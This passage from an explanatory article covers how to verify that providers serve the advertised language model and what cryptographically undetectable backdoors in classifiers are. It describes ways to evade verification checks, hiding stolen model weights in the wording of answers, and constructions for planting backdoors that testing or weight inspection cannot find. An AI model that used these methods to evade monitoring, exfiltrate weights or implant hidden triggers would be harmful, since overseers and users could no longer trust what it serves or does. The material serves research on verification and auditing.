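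|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's main result is near-perfect detection of 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, with no limit on the false-alarm rate. Keeping that rate to 1% or below takes about 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few pages of text.

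The check missed the small temperature change because honest runs on different GPUs varied too much. When the verifier and provider used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Deciding which runs count as honest also takes some judgement. Hugging Face's widely used program differed from vLLM on this model about as much as the 8-bit cache did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

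A simpler test needs no seed and only checks how probable the tokens are on average. A provider serving a quantized model can cheat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average matches the reference. When this was tried, the simpler test's performance dropped to near chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

If the provider also sends compressed summaries of the model's internal activations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. But these summaries don't prove that the genuine model generated the text, because a provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it afterwards and send correct summaries.

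At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so no seed is needed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's and SiliconFlow's scores were consistent with the precision they advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that something differs from the reference, not that the model is worse. A dishonest provider could also evade the check by serving the genuine model when a customer sets the temperature to zero and a different model otherwise.

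### Limiting hidden messages in a model's answers

A shared seed also limits how much someone could hide in a model's answers, because it leaves little freedom in the choice of words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a thief who controls a company's inference server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights. The company watches all other routes, so the thief encodes the weights in the wording of ordinary answers, which an accomplice collects as a customer.

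A sample-comparison test can't rule this out. With the seed, however, a verifier can list the tokens that an honest machine might have produced at each position, allowing for rounding. If this set A_t has only one member, the thief must send that token and conveys nothing. Otherwise the token carries at most log₂|A_t| bits, so an answer that passes the check can hide at most

Σ log₂|A_t| bits,

where the sum runs over all positions. The bound holds for any encoding, even if the accomplice knows the seed.

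In their experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one admissible token. They had to refine the rule because the scoring method marked about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens as extremely suspicious. The refined rule allows a suspicious token if it is among the model's top few choices, and counts it as a possible leak of a few bits. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the possible leak totaled less than 0.5% of what a thief could send by choosing every token freely. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

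The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who could otherwise send about 17 bits per token, which would produce gibberish. Text that reads normally can hide only about as many bits as its entropy, or 2.7 per token in the news summaries from the UWBench tests. For a thief who already stays within that limit, the slowdown is closer to 30-fold. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that an accomplice could also reduce the 200-fold figure to between 60 and 118 by using prompts designed to make the output less predictable.

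In Rinberg and colleagues' scheme, the company also needs a log of prompts, answers and seeds that the thief can't alter, a verification server outside the thief's control, and a secret random choice of which answers to recompute. The scheme does not stop a thief who uses other channels, such as the timing of responses.

### Who chooses the seed

The check is unreliable for short answers if the provider can choose the seed after writing the answer. In the two-word example, an unrelated text of twenty words matches all the predictions for about one seed in 54,000, so a provider could try seeds until one matched. For 200 words, only about one seed in 10⁴⁷ would match, which makes the search infeasible.

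Customers can prevent this by choosing the seed themselves, which vLLM allows for each request. Otherwise, the provider can commit to a seed before seeing the prompt by publishing a hash, a short code that fixes the seed without revealing it. If neither side trusts the other to choose at random, they can use a coin-flip protocol, in which one side commits to a number, the other announces its own, and the sum becomes the seed. The system proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) would use such protocols wherever it needs random numbers. It would hash all traffic in and out of a data centre so that inspectors under an international AI agreement could later demand the original data. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar arrangement in which the operator must show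 that permitted computations predict randomly selected outputs well.

The verifier also needs to know the exact sampling procedure. With speculative sampling, for example, it needs a record of whether each token came from the draft model or was a replacement, and Karvonen and colleagues have only sketched a way to check this case. A secret watermark key replaces the agreed random numbers, so an undeclared watermark looks like a wrong seed. A company that declares its watermark has to share the key with the verifier.

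Above all, the verifier needs the reference weights. So customers can check providers of open models, but only the developer, or auditors it gives access to, can check a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

### Alternatives

Some newer systems remove the numerical noise instead of tolerating it. *EigenAI* (2026) records the seed in a receipt and fixes every step of the computation. In 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, the results were identical to the last bit, but another type of GPU gave slightly different numbers. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them reproducibly, and discards everything after the first mismatch.

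Trusted hardware can certify which program and weights it is running without recomputation, but customers have to trust the chip maker, and the provider has to install the system. In a test by Cai and colleagues, it reduced the throughput of a busy server by less than 3%. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would not require trusting the chip maker, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

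Customers who see only the output text still have to compare samples, although this has become cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to give different answers, because a small change in the weights can then noticeably change how often each answer appears. The method needs about a thirtieth of the budget of comparable earlier ones, and the paper reports running it on 131 endpoints. It can show that a model has changed since the last check, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), whether samples reveal a 4-bit version still depends on the model and the prompt.

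### What a pass proves

If a response passes the seed check, its tokens are those the reference model would have produced with that seed, apart from small numerical differences. The check does not test whether the reference model is safe. If the model's developer planted a backdoor, the verifier's copy contains it too, so recomputing an answer that the backdoor changed gives the same changed answer.

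The check can expose a backdoor that the provider added to its own copy of the model, but only if the verifier recomputes a response to an input that activates the backdoor. An auditor's test prompts are unlikely to include such an input. A random sample of real traffic might include one if somebody is using the backdoor often enough.

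## Backdoors that no query can find

An attacker can plant a backdoor so that testers are practically certain not to find an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that finding such an input can be as hard as forging a digital signature. Their result applies to every efficient procedure for training a classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

### The bank's loan classifier

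Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and outputs a decision to approve or decline. When the company delivers the classifier, the bank tests it on applications the company has never seen and finds it as accurate as promised.

But the company has kept a secret key, which lets it get the classifier to approve any application by changing a few details. It sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's accuracy test can't reveal the backdoor, because none of the test applications contains such a change.

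Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the client most exposed to these backdoors as a company without machine-learning experts that gives a contractor its data, lets the contractor choose the type of model, and tests only the finished product.

### Two training algorithms and an activation algorithm

The formal definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h. Its output is 1 (approve) or −1 (decline). A backdoor consists of two further algorithms:

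- Backdoor takes examples from the same source and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret string, the backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the backdoor key, and returns a changed input x′.

The two inputs have to satisfy

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The first condition requires the changed input to stay within a distance γ of the original, so that a cleaned application still looks like the customer's own. The second requires the classifier to reverse its decision on the changed input.

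These conditions alone are easy to meet. Most classifiers have adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Choi and Wu (2026) give one reason in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on an MIT lecture. If an input consists of d independent random bits and the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, then almost every input is within a few times √d bit flips of one that the classifier gets wrong. For a million bits, about 3,000 flips are enough for 99% of inputs. But anyone may be able to find such examples, and unlike a backdoor, they don't exist for every input. For long inputs, a backdoor can also need far fewer changes.

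Undetectability is the demanding part. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm D that can query the classifier but not look inside it,

|Pr(D answers 1 when querying h) − Pr(D answers 1 when querying h̃)| ≤ negl(n).

D may choose each query based on earlier answers. The condition must hold for any data, so the company can't rely on the bank having unusual customers.

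### Hiding the backdoor behind a digital signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key for producing signatures and a public verification key for checking them. The scheme is secure if no efficient forger can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many messages they chose. Quanta Magazine credits Goldwasser and two colleagues with the first scheme with a rigorous proof of security, in 1988. Cryptographers later showed that such schemes exist if one-way functions do.

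The backdoored classifier treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

h̃(x) = the output the attacker wants, if x carries a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise.

The classifier contains only the verification key. The company keeps to itself the signing key, which is the backdoor key. The theorem is that every efficient training procedure has a backdoored counterpart of this kind, and that the backdoor is black-box undetectable if one-way functions exist.

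The proof has two steps. First, imagine a tester who queries either h or h̃. Both give the same answer to every input without a valid signature, so the tester sees no difference before submitting an input that has one. It follows that

|Pr(D answers 1 when querying h) − Pr(D answers 1 when querying h̃)| ≤ Pr(D submits an input with a valid signature).

Second, suppose that some efficient tester could submit such an input with noticeable probability. A forger who knows only the verification key could then train an honest classifier, add the signature check to it, and let the tester query the result. The forger would check every query and keep any valid signature. This forger would succeed as often as the tester does, which the security of the signature scheme rules out.

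The forger in this argument has the complete description of h̃, so the argument also applies to a tester who has it. Without the signing key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

The loan example is less strict than the theorem about how much room the input must have for the hidden change. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest hiding the change in the last bits of the requested amount. If only ten bits were free, a tester could find the backdoor by trying all 1,024 versions of one declined application. The input must have room for an entire signature, which takes 512 bits in the widely used Ed25519 scheme. A photograph or a long prompt has plenty of room, but a short application form might not.

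### A billion test queries

Suppose a random input passes the check with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. A billion random queries would find a trigger with probability about 3 in 10³⁰. A tester who had sent a billion queries per second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in a trillion of finding one.

If inputs are 1,000 bits long and one in 2¹²⁸ is a trigger, there are 2⁸⁷² triggers, or more than 10²⁶². Every ordinary application has one nearby. A random search fails because other inputs vastly outnumber the triggers.

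Choosing queries more cleverly than at random does not help much against the simple version of the backdoor, which responds to a fixed random pattern. The classifier reacts only when every bit of the pattern matches, so a near miss looks like any other query and does not reveal which bits to change. But someone who obtained a few triggers could work out the pattern and use it on other inputs. Signatures prevent this too, because the proof covers every efficient strategy.

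### Seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones

The bank might catch a few cleaned applications, or a customer might try to start their own profile-cleaning business. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggers does not help anyone produce new ones.

The definition of non-replicability compares two people who lack the backdoor key. Alice has the classifier and can also request the triggered version of any input she chooses, as often as her running time allows. Bob has only the classifier. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs on which the classifier gives opposite answers, and Alice may not reuse a trigger she received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for any efficient strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that succeeds only negligibly less often.

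The comparison is necessary because an ordinary classifier has natural adversarial examples, which both of them might find. Choi and Wu use a simpler definition, under which nobody without the key can find a nearby input that reverses the output. An ordinary classifier would fail to meet this definition however good its backdoor was. The definition suits a classifier that would have no adversarial examples if the company had trained it honestly. For such a classifier, every input to the backdoored version has a trigger nearby, and Alice can't find a new one however many she has seen.

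The proof shows that Bob can supply his own examples. He generates new signing and verification keys, replaces the company's verification key in the classifier with his own, and signs whatever inputs Alice would have asked about. Alice can't forge a signature, so any new pair she finds must exploit a natural weakness of the classifier. That weakness exists whichever verification key the classifier contains, so Bob can find it by following her strategy with his own examples.

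This lets the company keep its monopoly. The bank can block each cleaned application it catches, but that doesn't help it predict the next one. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues lacks this property because it adds the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find the vector.

However, undetectability protects the company only while nobody else has a trigger. If the bank sees an application next to its cleaned version, and a trivial difference between them reverses the decision, the bank has good reason to be suspicious. It still can't be sure, because a natural adversarial example might look much the same.

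### In what sense the outputs stay the same

The backdoored classifier gives exactly the same output as the honest one on every input that an efficient tester can find without the key. The two differ only on triggers, so their average behaviour is practically the same, but the company controls the backdoored classifier's worst-case behaviour.

A watermark's key gives its holder much less power. The holder can recognise the model's text but can't dictate what the model writes.

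Unlike watermarked text, the backdoored classifier's ordinary decisions contain no evidence of the change, since a classifier without the backdoor would have made the same ones. Even the company could not tell from a billion routine loan decisions whether the bank was using the backdoored version. It would have to submit a trigger and check the resulting decision.

The protection is also only computational, meaning that it holds only against efficient observers. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked. The US standards agency NIST (2025) therefore overstates the result by calling these backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", another term for statistically undetectable.

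### What a clean test result is worth

Practical tests of a model's behaviour cannot show whether it has a backdoor of this kind. Suppose that, before testing, the bank thinks one contractor in a thousand plants such backdoors. After a perfect test result it should still think so, because a clean classifier and a backdoored one would have produced that result equally often. No larger or more ingenious test set that the bank has the computing power to run would change this.

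Random tests can put an upper bound on the average failure rate. If N random tests produce no failures, the failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. After a billion tests without a failure, the bank can conclude that the rate is below 3 in a billion, and it will be right even if the classifier has a backdoor. But this doesn't protect the bank from the company's customers, who do not choose their applications at random.

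Tests of robustness have the same weakness. If a training method produced classifiers without any adversarial examples, the theorem implies that someone could make a backdoored version in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient query-based test could distinguish the two. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore see undetectable backdoors as a serious obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust.

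*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) extends the argument to safety evaluations of AI models in general. It considers models that behave differently in contexts that evaluators rarely sample. Evaluators who run too few tests to expect to meet such a context can't avoid some error in their risk estimate, even if they adapt their queries as they go. If recognising the context requires a secret, efficient evaluators without that secret can't tell safe models from unsafe ones. The paper concludes that examining a model's internals gets around these limits. That works for the signature backdoor, but not for the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hide from white-box observers.

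These results show that such models can exist, but they are not evidence that any particular company has built one. A clean test result is not evidence for or against a backdoor. Quanta Magazine described the results as mainly of theoretical interest. NIST wrote in March 2025 that such backdoors would pose "significant challenges" for managing AI supply chains if they proved practical.

The theorem also concerns someone who controls the finished model and hides the backdoor on purpose. Cryptography doesn't protect accidental faults or crude triggers such as a fixed phrase, so testing can find both. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only mislabel training data can't obtain this protection either.

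So testing is still worth doing. Discussing other theoretical limits on defences, NIST argues that adversarial tests before release can close off many routes of attack and make a successful attack too difficult for some attackers. It adds that organisations may need further measures where the stakes are high. The bank must base its confidence that there is no hidden backdoor on something other than test results, such as knowing who trained the classifier and how, or examining the classifier itself.

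### Reading the network exposes the check

Someone who examined the classifier could find this particular backdoor. The signature check sits beside the original classifier, runs on every input and can overrule the normal output. Choi and Wu point out that anyone with the weights could inspect the check directly. Kim, one of the inventors, told Quanta Magazine that the check might even be ordinary code that "just says 'If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different.'"

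Goldwasser and colleagues show that a few layers of a neural network can carry out the check for certain lattice-based signature schemes, and that the resulting network looks more like a naturally trained one. But they could not prove that this hides the backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

An auditor who finds the check also finds the verification key, which is enough to recognise a trigger but not to create one. The bank could then run the check on all its old loan applications to see which ones carried a valid signature. A customer who can only send queries to a model on the company's servers can't do any of this.

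Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra have since tested the idea on more modern networks that classify images, in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). Accuracy stayed at 92.29% on one standard set of images and 80.11% on another when the images carried no valid signature, and fell to about 1% on both when they did. Reading the message and signature out of an image took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying it. An outsider might notice this delay, which the definition of black-box undetectability does not account for.

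In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a version for language models that works inside a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) states that no efficient attacker can activate this backdoor without the secret, even with access to all the weights, but that it is not fully white-box undetectable. Someone who examines the weights might therefore detect the backdoor without being able to find out what it does.

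## Backdoors that inspection of the weights cannot find

Anyone who reads the loan classifier's weights can find its signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also construct backdoors with no separate part to find. These backdoors hide a secret in numbers that would be random anyway.

White-box undetectability has the same definition as black-box undetectability, except that the distinguisher receives the complete description of the classifier instead of only querying it.

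### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues start from a family of training methods called random features. These methods give the network's first layer fixed random weights and train only the last step, which combines the first layer's outputs into a decision. Rahimi and Recht introduced the best-known version in 2007 to approximate kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, with less computation.

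An honest trainer draws every entry of each first-layer weight vector independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A dishonest trainer draws the vectors from a distribution with a hidden regularity, then follows the prescribed training procedure exactly. The backdoor key is a vector that exploits the regularity.

To prove that this is undetectable, suppose that an efficient auditor could tell backdoored networks from honest ones. Someone with vectors of unknown origin could then use them as a first layer, train the rest of the network and show it to the auditor. The network would be honest if the vectors were Gaussian and backdoored if they had the regularity, so the auditor's answer would reveal where the vectors came from. Detecting the backdoor is therefore at least as hard as detecting the regularity in the vectors, whatever the training data. Publishing the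 random numbers doesn't help, because they are the same vectors, which look Gaussian.

### Random Fourier features

In the first construction, the network computes m cosines and adds them up with trained weights w_i:

h(x) = sign(Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))).

Each g_i is a random weight vector and each b_i is a random number between 0 and 1. The backdoor key is a vector s for which every product g_i·s is very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5 or 3.5. Adding s to the input shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of whole turns, so every cosine changes sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, and adding 3.5 to the 0.1 gives cos(2π × 3.6), which is −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign, which reverses the decision. Since the products are only approximately half-integers, Goldwasser and colleagues have to assume that the sum is never extremely close to zero.

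This condition confines the weight vectors to thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. In d dimensions the key has length 2√d, so the layers are 1/(2√d) apart. When d = 100, the spacing is 0.05 standard deviations, and about 120 layers lie within three standard deviations of the centre. Along the direction of the key, the weight vectors' distribution is a series of narrow spikes under a bell curve, but along almost any other direction it looks like an ordinary bell curve. The variance is practically the same in every direction, so methods that search for unusual variance find nothing.

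The claim that nobody can find the layers efficiently rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors. An algorithm receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a Gaussian vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either every z is uniformly random, or

z = γ(y·u) + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret unit vector, γ is at least 2√d and e is a little Gaussian noise. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell which case it has. If there were no noise and the whole number were visible, d pairs would be enough to solve for u with linear algebra.

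An auditor who could detect the backdoor could also solve this problem. The auditor would keep only the pairs in which z is close to ½. If there is a secret, γ(y·u) is close to a half-integer, so the remaining y's lie in layers and γu is the backdoor key. Otherwise, the remaining y's are ordinary Gaussian vectors. The auditor could tell which case it was by training a network on them and looking for the backdoor.

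Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that solving continuous learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* cites a later proof that starts from the ordinary learning-with-errors problem and does not need a quantum computer. Cryptographers rely on the same family of problems for encryption meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

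The trainer can also limit the key's changes to part of the input by using layered vectors for only d of the D input numbers. With D = 10,000 and d = 100, the key changes 100 numbers by about 2 each. This makes the trigger less conspicuous but reduces security, because the proof then relies on the difficulty of a lattice problem in 100 dimensions instead of 10,000.

The same September 2026 paper reports a working version written with standard Python libraries. In one test the network had 64 inputs and 1,200 cosines, and the key changed ten inputs. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key reversed 87% of its decisions, and more than 99% with thinner layers. Six statistical comparisons with a clean model found no significant difference.

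These results show that the trigger works, but they are weak evidence that it is well hidden. The tests checked for general departures from a bell curve and for differences in behaviour, not for a secret direction. Lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy to solve, and the paper warns that its parameter values have no cryptographic significance.

Like the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, this one is replicable, because activation adds the same vector to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

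### Users can do better without the key

Bogdanov and colleagues credit Christ and Gunn with a serious objection to the Fourier-feature backdoor. Users without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the trainer can make with it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the tampering stays hidden, but did not compare the trainer's ability to make such examples with everyone else's.

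A short calculation shows why the objection is plausible. If someone moves the input a distance r in any fixed direction, the correlation between the old and new values of a random cosine is

e^(−2π²r²).

At r = ½ this is only 0.007. The cosines are then almost unrelated to their earlier values, and the decision is close to a coin flip. The trainer's key has length 2√d, which is more than 6 even for d = 10. A user could change a single input number by half a unit and try another small change if the decision stayed the same.

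The Python experiment fits this explanation. A random fake key reversed 49% of decisions, so five independent attempts would reverse about 97%. The real key still works on the first attempt, without any queries. But the company in the loan example could not charge much for its service, because customers could get nearly the same result with a few guesses.

### Random ReLU networks

The second construction replaces the cosine with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The classifier outputs "yes" if the average of max(0, g_i·x) exceeds a threshold, and training determines only that threshold.

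An honest trainer again draws Gaussian vectors. The dishonest trainer draws them with slightly more variance, 1 + θ instead of 1, in a secret direction ν, which is a unit vector with only k of its d entries nonzero. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds λν to the input.

For an ordinary input of length 1, g_i·x has variance 1 and the average after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If θ = 1, λ = 2 and the input is at right angles to ν, the variance rises to 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. This triples the average to 1.20, which is above any useful threshold, so the backdoor can turn a "no" into a "yes" but not the reverse.

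Detecting the extra variance is the sparse principal component analysis (PCA) problem. PCA finds the directions in which data vary most, and it would expose ν if the network had far more weight vectors than inputs. But with 10,000 of each, chance alone makes the variance in some direction appear to be almost 4, so a true variance of 2 does not stand out. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible set of 100 entries, but there are about 10²⁴² ways to choose them from 10,000.

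The assumption that no efficient method exists rests in turn on the planted clique conjecture. If each pair among 10,000 people know each other with probability ½, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 20 members. If somebody then secretly introduces 50 of them to one another, those 50 form a group that is almost certainly too large to have arisen by chance. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect such a group if it is much smaller than the square root of the population, which here is 100. An efficient detector for the ReLU backdoor would disprove the conjecture.

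The key can't be too sparse, however. With θ = 1 and k = 100, each affected entry has a variance of about 1.01. Estimates from 10,000 vectors have a standard error of 0.014, which is too large to reveal the difference. With k = 10, the variance is 1.10, seven standard errors above normal, and an auditor can find the key by checking the entries one at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues state the assumption for a constant θ and any k up to about √d, which is too permissive for very sparse keys. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, requiring θ to be small compared with k√(ln d / m), where m is the number of weight vectors. That limit is about 3 for k = 100 and 0.3 for k = 10.

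The guarantee is also weaker than is usual in cryptography. Eggen and colleagues point out that the detector's advantage goes to zero as the network grows, but too slowly to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense. An auditor who received many models from the same trainer might therefore accumulate evidence of a backdoor.

A user may not need the key here either. Tripling an input of length 1 moves it a distance of 2, as in the example, and also raises the average to 1.20. Adding 2.8 to a single entry has nearly the same effect.

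### A backdoor hidden even from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in July 2026. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, and they prove that it gives the trainer a power that users lack. The theorem covers deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of independent Gaussian numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes A.
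2. The remaining layers, g, do not shrink or stretch distances too much. For some positive α and β, and for all u and v, α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random matrices of this kind are a standard way to compress data, because they approximately preserve distances between typical inputs. Under the second constraint, two inputs can produce almost the same output only if the first layer has already mapped them close together.

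The backdoor produces pairs of δ-colliding inputs, meaning different inputs x and x′ for which ‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ ≤ δ, where M is the whole network. A substantial change to the input leaves the output almost the same, unlike in the loan example, where a small change reversed it. If a filter compares pictures by the network's outputs, a collision could make it mistake a harmless picture for a banned one.

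The key z is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the trainer can add z to any input and get a collision. To plant the key, the trainer picks z at random and adjusts each row of an ordinary Gaussian matrix so that its product with z is tiny. The adjustment changes each entry by about 1/√n. For an image of 784 pixels that is 0.036, compared with a typical entry of about 1.

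Bogdanov and colleagues measure the trainer's advantage by the backdoor's strength. This is the smallest output distance that an efficient user can achieve with any two inputs, divided by the largest distance that the trainer gets by adding z. A strength above 1 means that the trainer can make closer collisions than anyone else. They prove that

TV(honest model, backdoored model) is at most of order √(m/n), and

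strength is at least of order (α/β) × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2+ε)).

The first bound omits logarithmic factors, and ε can be any positive constant. Stronger compression therefore makes the backdoor harder to detect and more powerful.

The factor 2^(n/m) comes from counting possible keys. There are 2ⁿ of them. The product of a Gaussian row with a given key has standard deviation √n, so it falls within κ√n of zero with probability about 0.8κ when κ is small. All m rows do so with probability (0.8κ)^m. An honest matrix therefore contains, on average,

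2ⁿ × (0.8κ)^m

keys of this quality. That number is at least 1 until κ drops to about 2^(−n/m). The trainer can plant a key as good as the best ones that honest matrices contain by chance. Those keys are useless to everyone else because finding one, or even coming close, would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

The total variation distance is not exactly zero because the planting procedure makes matrices with many good keys more likely. It multiplies the probability density of each matrix by the number of good keys in it, divided by the average number. If every matrix had the same number of good keys, the two distributions would be identical. Most of the proof shows that this number varies little.

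The backdoor leaves a slight trace in the weights. Fixing each row's product with z removes one of the row's n degrees of freedom, so the squares of all the entries in A add up to about mn − m on average instead of mn. This sum has a standard deviation of √(2mn), so the difference is √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, an auditor who uses this sum to test one model for the backdoor guesses correctly about 50.4% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can beat this one by more than a logarithmic factor.

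A fast algorithm for lattice problems would let users find collisions themselves, but it would not make the tampering easier to detect, because the hiding does not depend on any cryptographic assumption. The same algorithm could expose the backdoor in a Fourier-feature network.

### What the experiments tested

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar items. The first layer compresses the picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier that used the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, against at most 84% for purely linear models. In their example, adding a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot visibly changed the picture. Even so, the changed picture's embedding was much closer to the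 original's than another boot's embedding was.

They had to make the pictures greyer to leave room for the added noise, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. They chose embeddings because an ordinary ten-category classifier would have to compress its data again in a later layer, which the second constraint forbids.

The network is too small for the theorem to guarantee much. Since n/m is about 3, the factor 2^(n/m) is only about 8, while √(nm) is about 450. Unless the unstated constants are very favourable, the guaranteed strength is far below 1. By the calculation above, an auditor using the sum of squares would also guess correctly about 58% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave the exact distance for such networks to future work.

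They separately tested how hard it is to find collisions, using single matrices with n = 100. The table shows the length of Az for the planted key and for the best vectors found with three other methods. Smaller values mean closer collisions.

| Rows (m) | Planted key | Shortest column | First published algorithm | Second published algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
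| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted key was roughly 200 to 400 million times better than the best alternative. Keys this good fall outside the statistical guarantee, which for n = 100 and m = 10 covers κ only down to about 2⁻¹⁰, or a thousandth. The tested key was millions of times more precise than that, and by the counting formula, an honest matrix has on average fewer than 10⁻⁶⁰ such keys. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore try all 2¹⁰⁰ keys, find the planted one and be practically certain that somebody had put it there.

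Such a backdoor could at best be computationally undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this plausible but have not proved it. All rows of one backdoored matrix passed a standard test for a normal distribution, but this is weak evidence. They also tried LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. In matrices with up to 50 columns, it found the key only when κ was below about 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger matrices.

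Rounding would also limit the backdoor. A key that cancels to ten decimal places needs weights stored with about that much precision, but the 16-bit numbers common in current models have at most three or four significant digits. The proofs assume that weights can have as many digits as the construction needs.

### Hiding a backdoor by scrambling the whole program

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues took a different approach that works for many more models, including language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart.

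Obfuscation alone isn't quite enough to hide a backdoor, because a backdoored program gives different outputs on its triggers. The standard cryptographic solution is to put part of the program's input through a pseudorandom generator, which stretches n bits into 2n bits that look random, and activate the backdoor if the result matches a stored target. The trainer knows an input that produces the target. An efficient observer can't distinguish this target from a truly random string of 2n bits. But a random string is almost never a possible output of the generator, so a program with a random target would never activate its backdoor. It would behave exactly like the honest program, and obfuscation could hide the remaining difference between them.

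According to Eggen and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues convert a neural network into a circuit of logic gates, plant the backdoor with cryptographic tools, and convert the circuit back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues object that obfuscation is far too slow for practical use and that the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem therefore shows that a client can't tell a backdoored model from an honest obfuscated one, but a client who expected an ordinary trained network would notice the obfuscation immediately.

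### Trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 apply these ideas to networks whose layers have all been trained. Choudhary and colleagues planted backdoors in three types of image classifier, including a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 93% of the time. Three published detection methods did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

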